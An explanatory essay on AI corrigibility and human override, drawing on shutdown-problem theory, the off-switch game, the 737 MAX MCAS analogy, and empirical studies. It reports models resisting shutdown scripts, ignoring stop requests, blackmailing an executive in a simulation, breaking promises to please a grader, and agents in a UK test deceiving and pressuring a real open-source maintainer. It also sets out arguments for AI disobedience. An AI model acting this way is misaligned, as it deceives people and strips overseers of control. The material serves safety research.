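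Some forecasters think fear of China is a weaker reason to keep racing than it seems. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That seems plausible for companies that follow the leaders closely, but it wouldn't stop one American company from overtaking another unless the limits applied to all of them.

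Voluntary limits are also hard to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving such decisions to the industry at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA made every finding of compliance itself and could keep the aircraft on the ground until it was satisfied, so airlines and passengers did not have to take Boeing's word. No US agency yet has that power over an AI model.

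## The view that safety should rest on how the AI treats human correction

Spending caps and withheld passwords work regardless of what an AI agent is trying to do, but they cover only the harms somebody thought of, and a capable agent might find a way around them. Some researchers therefore want safety to rest on how the agent responds when people try to correct it. MCAS could not reconnect the trim motor after a pilot cut the power, but an agent that can run code and send messages might have ways to keep going after its operator tries to stop it.

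Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. A corrigible agent will cooperate when an operator decides to stop it, but the operator still has to notice that something is wrong.

### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why an agent might resist human correction. Suppose a delivery company's agent chooses whatever actions it expects will deliver the most parcels. If someone shuts it down, it can't deliver any more, so preventing the shutdown serves its goal even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

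The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. The programmers may realise that they should have told the agent to deliver parcels undamaged, and try to add that requirement. The agent will judge the change by its present goal, and more careful handling means fewer parcels delivered. It may fully understand what the programmers meant, but it is maximising the goal they gave it.

A corrigible agent would behave differently in four ways:

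- It would tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It would not deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- It would repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage.
- It would preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other agents.

Simple programs don't pose this problem, because they can't consider disabling a switch or misleading the person who might press it.

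Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of penalizing an agent for resisting correction, because the agent would still have a reason to resist and would also have a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the agent has no reason to resist.

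Rewarding the agent for shutting down is difficult because the size of the reward matters. If the reward is too small, the agent still gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The designer could try to balance the two through utility indifference, which gives the agent, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected to earn. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and won't give up any reward merely to change the chance of that happening.

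But the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it leaves out a shutdown function that would take even a little extra effort. It can also have a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. Building a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails is worth 10, because the formula values every outcome by what happens when nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place that happens only on heads.

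Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions. Even "shut down" was hard to define, because an agent putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of all its machinery at once.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a way to make the agent benefit from having a working off switch. In their model, the AI tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be negative, and it has three choices:

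- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth E[*U*], the average value of the action.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the person, who either allows it or switches the AI off.

If the person is a perfect judge, they allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. That is never lower than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is higher than both whenever the AI thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

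The AI waits because the person's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. A lightning strike could also switch the AI off but would give it no such information, so the AI would have reason to guard against lightning.

People are not perfect judges, and their mistakes can make waiting a bad choice. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

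0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

A perfect judge would stop the bad case, so waiting for one is worth 9. Now suppose the person errs at rate *e*, both by blocking good actions and by allowing bad ones. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 50 × *e* = 9 − 14*e*.

Waiting is worth more than 4 as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 36%. If the reviewer is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 5.5, so it is still the better choice.

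If the developer improves the agent so that the bad case happens only 1% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.4. Waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.4*e*, which is better only if the reviewer errs less than about 5% of the time. Waiting for the reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time now reduces the value from 9.4 to 7.3, because that reviewer, though no less accurate than before, has fewer bad actions to catch and more good ones to block by mistake.

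| Chance of the bad case | Value of the bad case | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting wins if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | 4 | 9 − 14*e* | 36% |
| 1% | −50 | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4*e* | 5% |
| 1% | −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9*e* | 34% |

So the case for a human veto weakens as machines improve, provided the stakes stay the same. But the stakes may well rise, because people give more capable agents bigger jobs. In the last row of the table, failures are ten times rarer but ten times worse, and the reviewer is worth consulting at almost the same error rate as before.

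The kind of error a reviewer makes also matters. In the middle row, a reviewer who never blocks a good action is worth waiting for even if they miss nine out of ten bad ones, but a reviewer who blocks 6% of good actions is not, even if they catch every bad one. The reviewer of a very reliable agent should therefore object only when they have a strong reason, unless a failure would be very harmful.

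Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

### When the AI's estimates are wrong

All of this arithmetic uses the AI's own estimates. Suppose the reviewer errs 20% of the time, and the agent believes the bad case has a 1% chance when the true figure is 10%. By the agent's figures, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 7.8, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6.2. The agent has bypassed the reviewer because of a mistake the reviewer could have helped to correct.

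A designer could try to prevent this by making the AI less sure of itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that an AI with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person's judgement is imperfect. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the AI ineffective, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

For uncertainty to make an AI accept correction, it also has to be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the same difficulty in formal models, where a programmer's error in describing what might be valuable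 can remove the AI's reason to follow a shutdown command.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The possible results are:

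| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goal.

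If either side could pass on everything it had observed, the other could safely make the decision alone. Partial measures have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can lead the AI to defer less often. Better displays may still be worth having because they never reduce the value of the best joint policy, but they don't guarantee that the AI will defer more.

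### The case for an AI that sometimes disobeys

One conclusion from this work is that a capable, well-meaning AI should not always obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders, some of which are mistaken. Unless the person never makes a mistake, a robot that works out what they want and acts on that does better than one that always obeys, because the obedient robot can do no better than its orders. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

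This is how people treat good professionals. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose on a prescription shouldn't simply hand over the pills.

The advantage disappears if the robot's model of the person leaves out something they care about. In simulations, a robot with such a model disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient.

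Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one anyway. If it would often have refused, its model of the person is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They wanted robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

### The case for accepting correction regardless

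Others conclude that an AI should accept correction even when it calculates that resisting would be better. A well-meaning AI might be right to resist, but an AI with subtly bad values could be just as confident that it was right, and nobody can yet reliably tell the two apart. If both accept correction, people sometimes lose the benefit of the good AI's judgement, but they can still fix the bad one.

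Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies this reasoning to a commercial product. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety above its broader ethics, because imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without Claude knowing. Safety here includes not undermining human oversight, and in particular the ability of the people legitimately in charge to adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems.

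Claude can still express disagreement through accepted channels or decline to continue with a task. *Being Broadly Safe*, the chapter on this subject, explains that oversight in Anthropic's sense "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic".

The constitution describes a case where Claude, in the middle of a task, finds evidence that the business using it is running a massive fraud. Thousands of people will be harmed, which is a good reason to intervene. But there may be an innocent explanation Claude doesn't know about, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Claude often can't check the evidence or consult a colleague. It also works in many conversations at once, so it could repeat the same error of judgement in many of them. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over intervening, and ideally to do so before starting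 the task, because a half-finished action can do more harm than finishing it or not starting.

The duty to accept correction does not require Claude to support correction attempts by someone who has stolen the model, or by a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the company's official processes. Without this exception, a thief could also make the model obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, and a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It describes how to design agents that are corrigible without being submissive as an unsolved problem.

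The exception brings back some of the original difficulty, because Claude has to judge who is legitimate. A model that has flawed values or has been deceived could judge wrongly and resist the people who should be correcting it.

Anthropic expects to give Claude more independence as people get better at checking whether it deserves trust. The company also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. The constitution is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build, but operators need other evidence that Claude will accept correction.

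### Making corrigibility the only goal

Some people think Anthropic has given Claude too many values of its own. A commenter on the forum discussion *Claude's new constitution* described acquaintances who prefer what they see as OpenAI's strategy of simply making models obey. They worry that a model with long-term goals could decide it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions has less to gain from subverting control.

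Max Harms took this idea furthest in his 2024 proposal *Corrigibility as Singular Target*. His agent's only basic goal would be to keep a chosen person able to correct it. It would do useful work because that person asked it to, and it would have no separate goal that correction could threaten.

The drawback is that such an agent has no ethics of its own, so if the person in charge orders something terrible, its goal gives it no reason to refuse. Whether this approach is better than Anthropic's depends on whether one is more afraid of an AI with bad values or of bad people in control of an AI.

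*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses the related idea of giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped its constraints, it would switch itself off. But if it couldn't reach its own switch, it might threaten or harm people to make them press it. Soares and colleagues saw the same danger in large shutdown rewards.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranked several goals instead of choosing one. In order of priority, the agent should:

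1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that are hard to reverse
5. do its task.

The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for bypassing the person. In the worked example, outcomes range from −50 to +10, so bypassing the reviewer can never gain more than 60 points. If the penalty for doing so always exceeds 60, the agent will wait, even for a reviewer who errs half the time, although waiting is then worth 2 and acting 4.

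Nayebi proved that an agent that follows this ranking exactly is corrigible in a one-step version of the game. When the agent acts over many steps with imperfectly learned goals, its chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. He also proved that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every setting where the agent can tamper with its reward and the reward wrongly favours some disasters.

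The proofs leave two problems. First, the agent has to learn what counts as, say, keeping the switch working, and it could exploit any gap in what it has learned. Soares and colleagues made much the same objection to penalties. Second, an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, Nayebi had to assume that the overseer stops the agent whenever the available evidence favours stopping, and that stopping it is safe. The assumption about the overseer, which is similar to one Boeing made about its pilots, already includes much of what makes override meaningful.

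Nayebi also shows that no general method can determine in every case whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. But checking a limited number of future steps is feasible.

### Whether corrigibility would last

Sceptics think corrigibility is unstable, because an agent that accepts correction today may find reasons not to accept it later. Deference that comes from uncertainty is especially likely to fade. The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations obeyed less as it learned more, and a real AI could become confident long before its confidence was justified.

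In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considered an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in anyone correcting its goal or its mistakes. Such an agent sees a human veto only as a risk to its goal. A goal of promoting human welfare doesn't remove the problem, because it gives the agent a strong reason not to kill people but a much weaker reason not to influence the few people who hold the veto. Suppose ten people oversee an AI that serves a million, and everyone's welfare counts equally. Even if the AI's influence destroyed the welfare of all ten, total welfare would fall by only one part in 100,000.

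People could then keep their formal authority without ever using it, because an operator with a working off switch would never see a reason to press it. Clark accepts that people dispute how common such agents are or will be, and that an agent with real doubts about its goal may prefer to defer.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a paradox in which a corrigible AI far more capable than people would have to accept limits that it could overcome. If it accepts them because it has the right values, developers must already have solved the problem of giving it those values. It might instead accept them because its design makes escape impossible, but nobody has shown that such a design exists. The remaining possibility is that the system might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile, but developers could only hope that it would reason this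 way.

Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, is more optimistic. He has argued that a roughly corrigible agent will want to help people find and fix its remaining faults, so developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right at the start. This seems plausible for faults the agent has no stake in hiding, but it is less convincing for a fault in the agent's willingness to accept correction, which is the fault that matters most here.

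### Doubts about the shutdown problem

Thorstad (2026) argued in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that researchers have not shown that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent probably has several. If it cares at all about human welfare or wishes, a catastrophe would be bad by its own standards.

Some of the formal arguments leave out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replied that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. The dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it wouldn't attack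 him.

In another result, Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar treat every goal that fits an agent's training as equally likely, including goals that lead it to avoid shutdown in new situations. Thorstad objected that trained models generalise better than this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

These are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but they don't show that agents will accept shutdown. The reply to Thornley depends on the agent caring about people's wishes and taking their warnings seriously, and a badly trained agent might do neither.

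The dispute matters in practice because corrigibility can make an agent less useful. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The agents learned to choose between long and short games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

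Thorstad pointed out that this indifference can make an agent perform much worse. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent plays the long game and collects 100, while an indifferent one chooses each game half the time and averages about 50. He thinks developers need to know more about how likely agents are to resist shutdown before they can judge whether such a loss is worth accepting. Evidence on this will be hard to get for the cases that matter most, since nobody can safely test an agent in a real catastrophe.

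## Whether lessons from a flight-control fault carry over to goal-directed AI agents

People who discuss AI safety online often bring up MCAS, and they draw two different lessons from it. Some think MCAS worked against the pilots who were supposed to be in charge of it. Others think people died even though it did exactly what its designers built it to do.

### Two readings of MCAS

The claim that MCAS fought its pilots starts from a comparison with cruise control, which switches off when the driver brakes. MCAS activated again after pilots countered it, and pulling on the control column didn't stop it. On this reading, MCAS was an early example of a machine that was not corrigible.

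That is a fair description of what the pilots faced, but it makes MCAS sound more purposeful than it was. MCAS reacted to a sensor reading, and would have pushed the nose down in the same way if the pilots had never touched the controls. It had no reason to prevent correction and no way to do so. It didn't stop the pilots from cutting power to the trim motor, and the writer who made the comparison admitted that it probably wouldn't have resisted a software update either.

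The opposite claim is that MCAS was aligned, meaning that it was trying to do what its designers wanted. They wanted it to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high, and it did so when a sensor falsely reported a high angle. If so, solving alignment would not make AI safe, because an aligned system can still act on false information.

The conclusion is sound, but MCAS is weak evidence for it. MCAS wasn't trying to do anything, and as one critic pointed out, by this standard a car that runs someone over is aligned too. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked about the failure of a single sensor, yet the argument treats the sensor failure as very bad luck for which the designers were hardly to blame. The crashes are a better example of the difference between what designers specify and what they want. Boeing wanted an aircraft that handled well, but it specified a response to one sensor.

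The difference between the two readings matters for override because an operator who notices a mistake can stop an agent that is only mistaken, but noticing is not enough to stop one that resists.

### Why an agent can be easier to stop

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the crew from Denpasar still had to fly on to Jakarta after they stopped MCAS. Someone who pauses a coding agent can usually take hours to work out what went wrong. They can copy the agent's files and records for a colleague to examine, restore an earlier version, and run the same step again with a small change to see what happens.

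An agent also depends on ordinary software to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model can only request that an email be sent, and a separate program with access to the account has to send it. People can therefore stop the agent by revoking that program's password or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This is an agent's closest equivalent to the 737's cutout switches. Cutting off access works only if the agent has no other way to act, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment.

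An operator can also question an agent. The Denpasar captain had to guess which system was moving his stabilizer, and guessed wrong, whereas a developer can ask an agent why it wants to delete a database column and get an answer in seconds. But the answer may be false, so the developer should check it against the files. Perez cites July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

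### Why an agent can be harder to stop

MCAS had no model of its pilots. Perez points out that the law has always treated people as capable of resisting attempts to stop them, and machines as inert. A train, for example, resists braking only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but the company's engineers and managers had planned the cheating.

Unlike MCAS, an AI agent can predict what its supervisors will do and try to change it. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, several leading models worked in a simulated company that was about to shut them down. They could read emails revealing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and they used this to blackmail the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived, so these rates don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that an agent can resist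 shutdown by pressuring the person who might order it, without tampering with the off switch.

The MCAS fault was also repeatable. The same false reading produced the same movement at the same speed, so investigators could reproduce it in a simulator and Boeing could correct it in every aircraft with one redesign. An agent may approach the same task differently each time, so a good result in one test is weaker evidence about the next run, and preventing one harmful approach may leave others available.

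Pilots had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer that relied on one main symptom and two switches. An operator whose agent has gone wrong may need to close accounts, restore files and warn people the agent has written to. Nobody can list all the necessary steps in advance for an agent that does many kinds of work.

Finally, the cutout switches were in the cockpit, where only the crew could reach them. An agent often receives requests to stop in the same stream of text as everything else it reads, so it has to judge who sent them. If it obeys every such request, it is easy to sabotage. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control of its system because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

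### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well agents can find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the task 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

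In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When another user called the change malicious, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent then swapped in a different harmful version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

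The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who had also become suspicious opened it only inside an isolated environment.

Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. One posted public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Ending the runs did not undo their effects, and staff had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

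AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. None of them tried to break out of the isolated environment.

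Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to generalise from, because one agent took most of the actions during a long effort and later agents built on what it had left. AISI stressed that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

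AISI also couldn't establish what the agents believed. iTnews reported that one agent had concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet the agent seems to have treated the developers on it as part of the exercise. If so, it acted on a false picture of its situation, much as MCAS did. Unlike MCAS, it then devised its own plan.

Experts disagreed about what to call this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions people made. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several companies kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. Both can be right, because AISI chose the conditions but didn't ask for a campaign of deception against a volunteer.

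Human override succeeded here partly because the maintainer was in the loop. The code could go no further without their approval, so ignoring the request was safe, whereas doing nothing on the MAX was fatal. The staff running the test were on the loop, but had no purpose-built monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

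### Palisade's shutdown experiment

The AISI agents stopped when staff ended their runs. Other experiments have tested what models do when they learn that a shutdown is coming and have a chance to prevent it.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the script and went on to answer more questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

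Nobody had yet told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told to put allowing shutdown above anything else. Perez notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though this holds the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's.

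Google DeepMind's interpretability team then argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told three models that shutdown came first and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models complied even when warned that they would be wiped and replaced, and also when the request came after they had finished the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

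A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, supports both groups' findings. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, even though its system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. It never resisted in another 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's, but that is too few runs to rule out a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

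Researchers on both sides largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, and that a separate drive to survive isn't needed to explain what they did. They disagree about how reassuring that is. If clearer instructions solve the problem, developers can write them. But being switched off would stop a model from finishing almost any task, and developers can't foresee every situation that needs such an instruction.

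Thorstad doubts that the experiment shows much about catastrophes, because no one would have been hurt if the models had carried on and it was only one study of one task. He also thinks the problem was mostly with Grok 4. This understates the evidence, since o4-mini also resisted, despite an instruction that most people would find clear.

A system's motive matters to an operator mainly because it affects which remedy will work. Crews had to stop MCAS even though it was not designed to preserve itself.

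### Later tests of stop requests

Palisade's models had to tamper with something to stay on, but an agent can fail more simply, by reading a request to stop and carrying on working. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to run a routine server health check and sent a halt notice after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check.

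Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials on the same set-up, so the result depends heavily on the model. In a related test with six models, only 23% of runs stopped when stopping required the agent's cooperation. Munirathinam then added a program outside the model that ended the run whenever the halt notice appeared. This worked in all 120 trials, which is unsurprising because the program didn't depend on the model's cooperation.

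The largest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), used more recent models. It inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and observed what each model did next. It tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agent could check whether a request came from its operator, which removed one good reason for ignoring it.

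Most models nearly always stopped when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of trials on any set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller test on these tasks without the check, and another in which they hid false stop requests in files the agents would read.

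| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Obeyed a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models couldn't check whether a request was real, those that most reliably obeyed real requests also tended to obey false ones. Fable 5 ignored almost every false request but also 23% of the real ones. When it could check, it obeyed all the real ones. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be sensible caution about who is asking, which developers can address by letting models verify requests, without changing the models' goals.

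Caution does not explain all of the agents' failures to stop. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Agents often explained that the task came first or was nearly done. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was running out and told to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Other failures were clumsy mistakes. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

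Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking it to stop, so such an agent would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the agents' instructions, and a goal learned in training might produce stronger resistance.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train agents partly by having an automated grader score their work. An agent can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

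The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For another, the documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

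| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest otherwise. The invented documents didn't cause the dishonesty, because the version had broken its promise about as often before reading them.

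Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or company leaders. Their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others. The team also tested the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified that party.

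These were not the versions of o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training may reduce the effect, or it may just teach the model what graders want in safety tests. That would be a serious problem for override, because the model might then comply with shutdown requests only when it detects that it is being graded. MCAS behaved the same way in a test as in service if it received the same inputs, so a more realistic simulator session could have corrected Boeing's mistake. A realistic test of an agent also has to keep the agent from recognising it as a test.

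### Which MAX lessons survive

The safest lessons to carry over are those that don't depend on how MCAS worked. However different its AI agents are from MCAS, an organisation can misjudge the people who supervise them, as Boeing misjudged the pilots who flew its planes. It should test those supervisors with the same screens, workload and misleading explanations they will face on the job.

Agents strengthen the case for a stop that works whatever the cause of the problem, because they may ignore a request to stop or try to prevent operators from stopping them. The stop should therefore cut off the agent's access from outside, where the agent can't change it. Flight 302 and the AISI incident both show that someone must also be able to repair what the machine has already done.

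Boeing's fix for MCAS carries over less well, because an agent with many possible routes to its goal has no single fault to correct.

Perez notes that no real-world rates exist for how often agents resist being stopped, and that in one set of realistic, harmless scenarios resisting shutdown was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. To show with 95% confidence that a model ignores fewer than one stop request in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, but ShutdownMod ran only 9,000 per model.

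More trials won't help if the models can tell they are in a test. Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models how likely each session was to be a test. Sessions built from standard benchmarks scored above 0.9 out of 1. Those built from real developers' work scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judging models gave genuine use. Tests built from real work are more convincing, particularly if they also give agents a chance to influence whether the request is sent. Companies that run agents could provide the most direct evidence by recording every time a person tries to stop one, how long it takes, and what the agent does in the meantime.

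## Whether people catch errors in work they do not fully follow

Even an agent that always stops on request will do harm if nobody notices that something is wrong. Most of the recent evidence on whether people notice comes from coding and office tasks, where researchers can plant an error and count how many people catch it.

### One dangerous command in each session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

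The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

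Approval fatigue would produce a drop like that. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who got through 50 prompts, their habits could explain part of the drop.

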